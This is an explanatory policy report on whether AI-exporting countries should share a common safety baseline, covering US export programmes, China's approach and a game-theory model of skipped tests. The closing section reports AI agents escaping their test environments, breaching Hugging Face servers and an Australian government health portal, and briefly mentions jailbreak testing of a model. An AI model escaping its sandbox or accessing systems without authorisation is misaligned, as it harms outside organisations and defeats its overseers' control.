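# Common AI safety standards among countries that export AI

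## What is an AI export, and what is a safety baseline?

An AI export is the sale or release of AI models, chips, data centres or AI services to users in another country. Companies in the United States, China, Taiwan and a few other places supply most of what the rest of the world uses, and their governments now help them sell it. Most of those governments either set their own safety rules for AI or have none. A model that passed demanding tests at home may therefore compete abroad with one that nobody outside its developer has tested. One proposed remedy is a safety baseline, which is a minimum set of tests and duties that several exporting countries would require of the same class of AI systems, wherever the buyer lives.

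What a safety baseline could achieve depends on what a company exports. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, usually thousands of them in a data centre. A company can keep the weights and chips at home and sell only the model's answers abroad, or it can send weights, chips or both to other countries. Each choice leaves the seller with a different degree of control.

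### Four forms of AI export

Selling access over the internet leaves the seller with the most control. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and foreign customers send requests and receive answers without getting the weights. The seller can check who the customer is, filter requests, keep records, change the model or cut the customer off. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5. Access began to return on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US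 lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

Releasing a model's weights for download leaves the developer with almost no control over the model. Anyone with enough computing power can copy it, run it in private and alter it by further training. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see who is running the model, and cannot fix or recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the risks as spreading internationally and irreversibly after release, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Developers can therefore act on the results of a check only if it comes before release. The agenda's priorities include testing for worst-case misuse, which means finding out what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm.

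Chips and data centres are physical goods, easy to stop at a border and hard to supervise afterwards. IFP, an American think tank that advised the US Commerce Department on export promotion, argues that selling chips directly means giving up both visibility and control as soon as the hardware leaves the country. This slightly overstates the loss, since the seller may still supply software updates and spare parts, and a licence can bind the buyer on paper. But a buyer who owns the chips can run any model on them, from any country. If an American company instead operates the data centre and rents out computing time, it can identify its customers, record rough patterns of use and end the service. US law has been unclear on whether such renting counts as an export. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a bill then before Congress,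 the Remote Access Security Act, meant to clarify that some foreign remote access to computers in the United States falls under export control authority.

A full-stack package bundles hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications into one sale. The American AI Exports Program, a US government scheme launched in 2025, promotes such bundles. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from IAPS, another American think tank, gives the example of OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia supplying the models, cloud service and chips for a data centre in a particular country, built to serve a stated set of applications. The contract determines how much control the sellers keep, by setting who owns the building, who operates it and who may load a different model. IAPS thinks the bundling itself lowers risk, because chips that run only American models for applications named in advance are much harder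 to divert or misuse. Much of that protection would be lost if the sellers or the buyer could later put the capacity to other uses, and IAPS found it unclear whether the sellers could.

### Who exports what

Trade statistics cover AI hardware fairly well but barely cover models. The World Trade Organization (WTO) tracks "AI-enabling goods", a broad class that includes semiconductors, servers and data transmission equipment. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) puts trade in these goods at $4.18 trillion for 2025, about a sixth of all goods trade. Growth has since sped up. *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (Keaten, 2026) reports a rise of 67% in the first half of 2026 over a year earlier. Many of the chips in this class end up in phones and cars, so the totals overstate the trade in AI hardware, but they still show where the hardware comes from. Allianz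 Trade, a credit insurer, puts China's share of the trade at 18%, followed by Taiwan at 12%, Hong Kong at 11%, Singapore at 7%, South Korea at 6%, Malaysia at 4% and Japan at 3%.

Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips and assembles many of the servers that hold them. According to *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026), its exports from January to August 2026 came to $574.3 billion, a third of which was data-processing machines. South Korea mainly contributes memory chips. Hong Kong is largely a transit point for technology going to mainland China.

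China exports the full range of AI products, from chips to models. *Global AI boom sees China's chip exports nearly double* (Jiang, 2026) reports more than $138 billion in exports of data-processing machines and parts for the first half of 2026. Chip exports were larger, at $177 billion, but *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (James, 2026) points out that the average exported chip was worth about a dollar and that rising memory prices inflated the total. A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the total is a poor measure of China's strength in that market. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also release many of their models as downloadable weights, which don't appear in customs data.

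The United States is the main seller of access to models over the internet, and its companies design most of the leading AI chips that Taiwan makes. IFP reports that in 2025 American companies accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States and directly operated more than a quarter of those facilities. No official figure exists for American sales of AI services. The WTO puts total US services exports at $1.2 trillion for 2025, the most of any single country, but explains that such statistics record what firms trade, not how they produce it. Its experimental estimate for the European Union, over $525 billion of "AI-enabled" services in 2024, counts services from firms that use AI in their work rather than sales of AI. Mistral in France and other European companies also export models, but on a much smaller scale than the American companies.

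Few countries export both AI models and the hardware they run on. A safety baseline for how models behave would apply mainly to American and Chinese developers. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also matter to such a baseline because these developers depend on hardware and components from those countries.

### The parts of a safety baseline

A working baseline has to include answers to six questions. The table lists the questions, each with an invented answer for a baseline aimed at biological weapons.

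| Part | Question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems does it cover? | General-purpose models above a set level of capability, including open-weight ones |
| Test | What must the tester find out? | Whether the model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen |
| Required result | What counts as a pass? | No more help than a novice could get from textbooks and a search engine |
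| Tester | Who runs the test? | A government institute, or a laboratory that it has approved |
| Publication | What does the public see? | The method and the result, without the dangerous details |
| Consequence | What follows a failure? | No release or export until the developer fixes the fault and passes a new test |

A rule with a badly defined scope can leave out the systems that matter most. A US export rule of January 2025, the "AI diffusion" rule, controlled the weights of some powerful models. The law firm King & Spalding notes that it exempted closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations and all open-weight models. Exempting open-weight models made some sense in a rule about who may receive a model, since anyone can already download them. But a safety baseline with the same scope would exempt models that developers cannot withdraw once they are released.

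The required result may be the hardest part to settle, and the dispute over Fable 5 shows what happens without one. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards around the time of the launch preparations, and that nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards generally. The government then acted, as Anthropic understands it, on a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws which other public models could also find. Anthropic objected that recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared, the government had published neither its order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not judge who was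 right. Despite all the testing, there was no public rule, set beforehand, on whether a narrow jailbreak counts as a failure and what the government may do about one.

Governments impose a safety baseline on a company and its competitors, whereas a company makes a voluntary pledge itself and can withdraw it. The two may involve identical tests. Several leading developers publish voluntary safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as typically built from if-then commitments, in which the company takes a stated measure if a model reaches a stated threshold.

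Technical standards describe how to measure or document something, and companies don't have to follow them until a law, a contract or a large buyer requires it. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that laws define what behaviour is acceptable and standards specify how a company demonstrates it. The paper's model is ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, which helped companies meet the European Union's data protection law. A safety baseline needs both laws and standards. It reaches further than an ordinary national law because it is the minimum that several countries' laws or licence conditions have in common.

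Export controls restrict who may receive a product. Under the diffusion rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security would generally have approved licences for advanced chips until a country had used up its allocation, and refused them after that. The rule did not consider how models running on those chips behaved. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Fable 5 order makes the distinction between restricting access and regulating model behaviour somewhat less clear, since the government used an export control to respond to a concern about a model's safeguards. Just Security calls the breadth of that order unprecedented.

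### Safety requirements and security requirements

A safety requirement is a rule meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, whether through misuse, error or loss of human control. A security requirement is a rule meant to prevent the theft or diversion of chips, models or data, or foreign access to them. A data centre could meet strict security requirements, with guards at the gate, a verified list of customers and a record of where every chip is, and still rent all those customers a model that nobody has ever tested to see whether it can help with biological weapons.

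Security baselines and safety baselines are easy to confuse because export policy uses the same vocabulary for both. IFP recommends "baseline security measures" for large sales of computing power, and suggests customer verification, cybersecurity requirements and precautions against chip smuggling. None of these involves examining what a model does. For evaluation, IFP separately recommends a toolkit that the buying country could use to test American models itself.

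Safety partly depends on security. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards as easily as someone who downloads an open model, and good test results for the original product don't make the altered copy safe.

### Harmonisation and mutual recognition

Countries that want to share a baseline can borrow two tools from ordinary trade, harmonisation and mutual recognition. Harmonisation means adopting the same rule. If Germany and Britain harmonise their rules on insulation and automatic shut-off for electric kettles, a manufacturer can build one design for both markets, but British officials could still require a second test in a British laboratory. Under mutual recognition, Britain would accept the German laboratory's certificate. This can work even where the rules differ. German and British plugs are different, but a German laboratory can test a kettle against the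 British plug rule, provided Britain trusts the laboratory.

For AI, harmonisation would mean a common test with a common pass mark, and mutual recognition would mean that one government accepted an evaluation done in another country. Government testing bodies already have a forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Wasi and colleagues argue that without shared standards, the same system can count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, and that the resulting duplicate assessments burden small companies most.

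A kettle from the factory will behave like the one tested in the laboratory, but an AI model may not. Wasi and colleagues stress that a model may respond differently to prompts that nobody tried at certification, and that its behaviour can shift with the setting in which people use it. Developers also update their models often. A certificate that other countries could rely on would have to specify the exact version tested and which changes require a new test. For an open-weight model, it could cover only the file the developer released, not the altered copies other people make from it.

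## How do governments promote AI exports, and what safety conditions do they set?

A government that helps companies sell AI abroad can set conditions for that help. The United States has a formal programme to promote AI exports and has published its conditions. Most concern the nationality of the suppliers, the origin of the hardware and protection against intruders, and none requires testing how an exported model behaves. China relies more on free releases of model weights, which involve no sale and so give officials no obvious opportunity to impose conditions.

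### From executive order to call for proposals

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025 to create the American AI Exports Program. The order's stated policy is to extend American leadership in AI and reduce international dependence on AI from adversaries. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme and invite proposals from consortia, which are groups of companies that bid together. The order accompanied the administration's AI Action Plan, which, as quoted by IAPS, calls for deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards".

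The order treats foreign regulation partly as an obstacle. It makes the Secretary of State responsible for supporting "pro-innovation" rules in partner countries and for analysing regulatory measures that may hurt the competitiveness of American products. If a buying country demanded its own safety tests, American diplomats might therefore argue against them. But the order also aims to spread American standards and "governance models" around the world, an aim that also appears in a White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*. Neither text would stop the government from making a safety test one of those standards.

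The department launched the programme on 21 October 2025, the last of the 90 days, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A week later it published a request for information in the Federal Register (2025) with 28 questions, and received 238 comments. It asked, among other things, what conditions consortia should meet to get federal support, beyond those already in law, and how far the programme should promote "high-quality technical standards" abroad. No question raised safety tests directly, but respondents could propose them in answer to either of these.

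The department then accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It wanted "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that could offer a complete package to many buyers, so applicants had to name a target market but not a customer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing American AI as built on "trusted hardware, secure data, and world-leading innovation". In the detailed rules, trust depends mainly on ownership and cybersecurity.

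### What a package must contain

The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package must cover five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems, which collect and prepare data for AI models
3. AI models and systems
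4. Security and cybersecurity measures for those models and systems
5. Applications for a particular use, such as healthcare, education, software engineering or defence

The software company Salesforce leads one of the packages the department has since approved. As Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, the package runs on Salesforce's cloud architecture and uses Informatica for data management. Customers get AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, running on models from Salesforce and other companies. A consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but a customer may buy only some of them.

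In each layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must belong to the consortium. One member, the "anchor", submits the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with experience supplying products or services abroad. American subsidiaries of foreign companies do not qualify.

The US-content rule applies to the hardware layer. If at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting American inputs, assembly and related services, the department presumes that the package meets the content part of its national interest assessment. This target could be hard to meet because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a chip that an American company designs but has made there may count for much less than its price. Because the rule is only a presumption, the department can still approve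 a package that misses the target or reject one that meets it.

The ownership rules for models are stricter. The company that owns a model's intellectual property must be at least 51 percent American-owned and American-controlled, and free of control by a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. For an open-weight model, an American company can meet the 51 percent requirement on the developer's behalf by handling deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. An American integrator could therefore build a package around an open-weight model from Mistral in France, but not one from Alibaba, because the call excludes open-weight models whose developers are based in a country of concern or under its control. The call does not address whether an American company could use a Chinese open-weight model that it has trained further and released under its own name.

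In exceptional cases, the department may also let a foreign company take a larger role as a "National Champion Enterprise", providing the models or the largest share of the hardware layer in a package for the company's home country. For example, Mistral could in principle supply a closed model for a package aimed at France, but not for one aimed at Morocco.

### How the government chooses packages, and what they get

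Officials first check that a proposal is complete, which should take no more than 14 business days. The Commerce Department then reviews it with the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, and aims to decide within another 60 days. The department sets no limit on the number of packages and uses no scoring formula. It designates every proposal it judges to be in the national interest, after considering compliance with the programme's rules, the goals of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. Unsuccessful applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals.

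Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That was three times what the Commerce Department had expected, department official David Fogel said in IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials worried that the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff for their growing commercial diplomacy work. Under the call's timetable, even a complete application filed on the last day should have had an answer by late September, but the Commerce Department announced its first 33 designations on 16 November.

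By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. A second phase, which was due to open on 30 November, is for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single deal and need to supply only the layers it involves. The department is also setting up a permanent office, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the primary national gateway for these exports.

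A designated package goes on a "menu" that American commercial diplomats present to foreign governments and companies. It may then receive several kinds of help:

- **Advocacy.** American officials introduce the consortium to their foreign counterparts and may argue for its bid. The department can also present the package at official events.
- **Licence review.** If the package includes chips or other items that need an export licence, the consortium's application can get priority. Officials still decide each licence under the ordinary law.
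- **Financing referrals.** The department passes the consortium's request on to the government's lending and investment agencies. The executive order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which protects investors against losses from events such as expropriation.

Designation guarantees none of this. Each financing agency applies its own rules, and the government may support a rival consortium for the same contract.

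It is unclear how much this help matters. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce's designation is consistent with their worry, since the company reports that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. But a quicker licence or a government loan could matter a great deal to a smaller company, or to any consortium whose package depends on scarce chips.

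### The American conditions, one by one

The table covers the conditions in the executive order and the call for proposals. Conditions labeled "Security" are meant to prevent theft, diversion or foreign access, as in the previous section. Those labeled "Neither" concern industrial policy or administration.

| Condition | Where it appears | Safety or security? |
|---|---|---|
| The package covers all five layers | Order and call | Neither |
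| One of the layers is security and cybersecurity for models and systems | Order and call | Security |
| The package complies with export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user policies | Order and call | Security |
| The proposal names target markets, explains who will build, own and operate the infrastructure, and lists the federal support it seeks | Order and call | Neither |
| The anchor is an American company with international experience | Call | Neither |
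| The largest supplier in each layer is a consortium member | Call | Neither |
| No member, subcontractor or local partner comes from a country of concern or is under its control | Call | Security |
| The consortium discloses any hardware-layer products or services from such companies | Call | Security |
| At least 51 percent of hardware value is US content, as a presumption | Call | Neither |
| The model's owner is free of control by a country of concern | Call | Security |
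| The model's owner is at least 51 percent American, with the exceptions above | Call | Partly security, partly industrial policy |
| The package contains no open-weight model from a country of concern | Call | Security |
| The proposal describes privacy and security measures, and the cybersecurity standards they follow | Call | Security |
| The proposal identifies items, destinations and uses that may fall under export controls, and describes a compliance programme | Call | Security |
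| The proposal describes foreign competition and explains how the package serves the national interest | Call | Neither |

Suppose a consortium offers hospitals an AI assistant for prescribing drugs. The assistant's chips contain enough American value to qualify, its model belongs to an American company and its cybersecurity follows the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government body. The consortium could win designation without showing how often the assistant recommends a dangerous dose or finding out whether the underlying model gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon. The buyer or the consortium might run such tests anyway, but the programme doesn't require either of them to.

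Some of the security conditions may also make the product safer. For example, measures that stop an outsider from hijacking the hospital's assistant would protect patients as well as data. When officials assess national security, they may also consider "other risk-mitigation considerations", a phrase broad enough to include a model's dangerous capabilities. This lets them ask about safety, but the phrase does not specify which tests applicants must run or what results they need. The call does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own AI testing body.

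Chips that need an export licence are subject to further conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule the department published in November, restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The department also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this licence requirement if they meet reporting duties. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them.

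These are all security requirements. The rule takes some account of what the chips are for, since it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, from its restriction on rented computing power. But it does not require anyone to test the models that customers train on the chips.

The U.S. Department of Commerce also makes agreements directly with governments. In the same month, it announced a deal that allows Qatar to receive tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

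### Pax Silica

The export programme promotes particular packages. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative launched in December 2025, covers the supply chain behind them, from critical minerals to chips and data centres. Early participants included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India joined in early 2026. The founding declaration is a political statement and sets no test for AI models. Its signatories want reliable supplies from one another and want to keep sensitive technology and infrastructure out of the control of countries of concern.

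In August 2026 the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The San Francisco Declaration followed in November. Reports differ on whether nine or ten governments signed it.

Pax Silica matters to a safety baseline mostly because its members include the main designer of AI chips and countries that make memory chips, supply manufacturing equipment or pay for large data centres. These governments could use it to agree on safety tests for the models that run on this hardware. They might prefer to keep safety out of it, since agreeing on supply is already hard and some of them compete for the same investment.

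### China's approach

China's best-known AI exports, the open-weight models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies, are free to download. A hospital in Nairobi could download one, run it on rented chips and adapt it to Swahili without signing a contract or telling the developer. The developer gains a reputation and perhaps a future customer for its paid services. A safety condition on sales would not cover this kind of export.

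Chinese companies also sell infrastructure. For example, Alibaba's cloud division announced in September 2025 that it would open its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. In such data centres, the Chinese company keeps the same control over its customers as an American operator would.

The Chinese government set out its international policy in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan supports open-source development and promises developing countries help with infrastructure and skills. Its safety section calls for risk assessments, a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, and the sharing of information about threats. As written, this comes closer to a safety baseline than anything in the American call for proposals. But the plan is a diplomatic document. It lacks most of what a working baseline needs,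 including a specific test, a pass mark and a consequence for failure, and Chinese companies can export without following it.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters. China presented it as a way to coordinate AI governance and give developing countries more of a say. The offer has some appeal because many of those countries have no large AI developer and have had little influence over rules written elsewhere. The organisation could also help Chinese companies win customers and spread Chinese technical standards, much as the American programme is meant to do for American companies and standards. The proposal gave few details and left open whether the organisation would set or run safety tests.

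China restricts some AI exports. In October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce announced that it would add 40 products to a list that requires registration before export, some in AI and others in biotechnology and solar power, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. The government learns from registration what is leaving the country, but registration is not in itself a safety test. China's domestic safety rules for generative AI don't cover exports, because they apply to services for the public inside China.

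### Chinese models inside American companies

Chinese open-weight models are also used in the United States. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap.

The security risk of using a Chinese model depends partly on how a company runs it. A company that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to the Chinese developer, but the model itself could still be unsafe. For example, it might write insecure code in certain situations or help with requests that it should refuse. A ban based on nationality would remove that danger for Chinese models but wouldn't address the same fault in an American or French model. A test could find the fault in any of them, although hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is hard to find. Someone mainly worried about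 deliberate sabotage by a rival state might therefore reasonably want both a test and a restriction on origin.

The export programme's ownership rules bar Chinese open-weight models from designated American packages, but they do not prevent an American company from building a product on one and selling it abroad without the programme's help.

### Two smaller exporters

France's main AI exporter is Mistral, which sells access to its models and releases the weights of some of them. It appeals to buyers partly as an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. Mistral's models must follow the European Union's AI Act when the company places them on the EU market, but the Act's duties are not a condition of French support for sales elsewhere. A company that sells the same model everywhere may still apply its European testing and documentation to sales outside the EU.

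The UAE buys chips and exports AI models, investment and data centres. The government-backed Technology Innovation Institute releases the Falcon family of open-weight models, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has announced projects abroad, including a data centre in Kenya with Microsoft. In February 2025 the UAE also agreed with France to finance a one-gigawatt AI campus there. Because the UAE depends on American chips, the US government sets some of the firmest conditions on its AI industry. When the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements.

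The last table compares what these exporters require before a sale that the government supports, or before an export that it must authorise.

| Exporter | Main forms of support | Security, origin or trade conditions | Required safety test of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, designated packages | Advocacy, priority licence review, financing referrals | Ownership limits, cybersecurity measures, export-control compliance, a presumption of 51 percent US hardware content | None |
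| United States, advanced chips that need a licence | Government agreements such as the one with Qatar | Checks on customers and their owners, limits on renting to companies from China and certain other countries | None under the November 2026 rule |
| China | Diplomacy, encouragement of open-source development, help with infrastructure and skills | Registration before export for listed products | None in the Action Plan, which recommends testing in general terms |
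| France | Diplomacy and investment partnerships | EU and national export controls | No export-specific test known; the EU AI Act applies to models on the EU market |
| UAE | State-backed investment and partnerships | American security and reporting terms for American chips | No export-specific test known |

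## Why might exporting countries gain from a common baseline?

No major exporter appears to require a safety test before it supports the sale of an AI system abroad, but any of them could introduce one alone. Advocates of a common baseline therefore have to show that it would give exporters something that good national rules can't. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis et al., 2024) warns that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that some AI issues don't need it. It looks for four things that can make cooperation worthwhile: harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to escape strict rules by moving, unequal capacity to govern, and the value of compatible rules. The main arguments for a common baseline correspond roughly to these.

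### Competition can push exporters to skip tests

The argument from competition has three premises:

1. Testing costs an exporter money and time.
2. An exporter that skips the tests takes sales from one that doesn't.
3. All exporters would be better off if everyone tested than if nobody did.

If enough sales are at stake, each exporter will skip safety tests even though all of them would prefer that everyone test. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes harmonising national rules for frontier models and expects the institutions involved to build up pressure against such free-riding.

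A simple game shows when the argument works. Suppose two exporting countries, A and B, each earn 10 from selling AI abroad. Testing costs an exporter 2. Each untested export does 3 of harm to each country, for example through cyberattacks that hit both. If only one exporter skips the tests, it takes 4 in sales from the other.

If both test, each gets 10 − 2 = 8. If both skip, each suffers the harm from two untested exports and gets 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. If only B skips, B gets 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. A pays for its tests, loses sales and still suffers the harm from B's export, so it gets 10 − 2 − 4 − 3 = 1.

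| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| **A skips** | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever A does, B gets 3 more by skipping the tests. It gets 11 instead of 8 if A tests, and 4 instead of 1 if A skips. The same is true for A, so both skip and get 4, although both would get 8 if they tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A's government can't solve it with a national rule, because A would drop from 4 to 1 if B's government didn't also require tests. An agreement would help if an exporter would lose more by breaking it than the 3 it gains by skipping.

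All this depends on how sales respond to testing. Let *c* be the cost of testing, *h* the harm from one untested export, and *s* the sales that an exporter that tests loses to a rival that doesn't. An exporter that skips testing saves *c* but suffers *h* in extra harm. It also gains *s* if its rival tests, or avoids losing *s* if its rival skips. Skipping therefore leaves the exporter better off when *s* is greater than *h* − *c*, which is 1 in this example.

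Suppose instead that buyers avoid untested systems, so that sales worth 4 move from an exporter that skips testing to one that tests, and *s* is −4. If its rival tests, an exporter that skips gets 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, compared with 8 if it tests. If its rival skips, an exporter that tests gets 10 − 2 + 4 − 3 = 9, compared with 4 if it skips. Both exporters therefore test out of self-interest, without needing an agreement.

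Theory shows that races are possible, but it can't settle whether *s* is above or below the threshold in the real world. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews earlier models, including one by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms share the risk of a disaster and can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Similarly, a larger *h* makes skipping less attractive in the exporters' game.

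*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour affected how safely people played. If governments behave similarly, a country with a small share of the market might be the first to drop its tests. But the race was short and simplified, and the findings came from exploratory analysis. Unsafe choices also put only the player's own results at risk, whereas in the exporters' game much of the harm falls on the rival.

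Officials and companies often talk as if *s* were large. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks argued that the previous administration's rules had held American companies back without asking whether China would do the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes this reasoning, also quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to countries with little oversight. Such statements are weak evidence about sales, because companies have an interest in lighter rules, but they may still affect policy. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought that race dynamics directly increase lobbying for deregulation. Governments might then weaken their rules because they believe *s* is large, whether or not it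 is.

Purchases would be better evidence. Airbnb's chief executive did not list safety tests among the reasons for relying on Alibaba's Qwen. This is consistent with buyers not rewarding testing, but it is only one remark about one company. A proper measurement would compare sales of similar models with and without independent test results. My best guess is that *s* is positive for a start-up choosing a free model to write code and negative for a hospital choosing software to prescribe drugs.

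A large buyer can also change *s* without any agreement among exporters. If the European Union requires the same test from every seller, no seller gains sales there by skipping it. A company might try to evade the requirement. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between regulators, models a sequence in which a government regulates, companies adapt or evade, and the government then tolerates the evasion or extends its rules across borders. Evasion is easiest with downloadable models and in small markets that a seller can leave without losing much revenue. Competition is therefore a reason for a common baseline mainly where exporters sell to countries that have no effective test of their own.

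The game also leaves out harm to the buying country. If an untested export did another 5 of harm to its buyers, neither exporter's payoff would change. Exporters gain from a baseline only if enough of the harm falls on them. If each untested export did only 0.5 of harm to each exporter, both would prefer that neither tested, because testing would lower each one's payoff by 2 and spare it only 1 of harm from the two exports combined.

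### Harm crosses borders

A government answers mainly to its own citizens, so it may tolerate a risk that falls mostly on foreigners, whose own governments may have no control over the developer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the dangers of powerful AI systems as global externalities, meaning harms to people in other countries who had no part in the decision. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, concludes that individual countries struggle to contain such risks but can't escape them. France warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General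 Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

This can be a problem even if testing has no effect on sales. If *s* is 0 and the cost of testing rises to 4 in the exporters' game, an exporter that tests pays 4 to spare itself 3 of harm, so it prefers not to test. But its test would also spare the other exporter 3 of harm. Each exporter gets 6 if both test and 4 if neither does.

The World Internet Conference report cites a rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, as evidence of growing risk. The database draws on news reports, so part of the rise may reflect greater press interest. The totals also don't show how many incidents crossed a border. Two cases from the summer of 2026 are more informative.

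On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported, including customers of other AI infrastructure services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

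Hugging Face, the best-known victim, has its headquarters in New York, in the same country as OpenAI. The second case clearly crossed a border. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. It retrieved some non-public data, but the portal held only aggregate figures, and the government found no access to personal information. The direct harm was modest. Australia closed the portal, which many researchers used, and moved the data to more secure systems.

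Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected strongly to OpenAI's delay in telling his government about the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company told Australia only on 10 September, nearly three months after the breach. It sent the news to an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

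OpenAI is based in California, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. But a state official told a hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois share the same definition of a reportable incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

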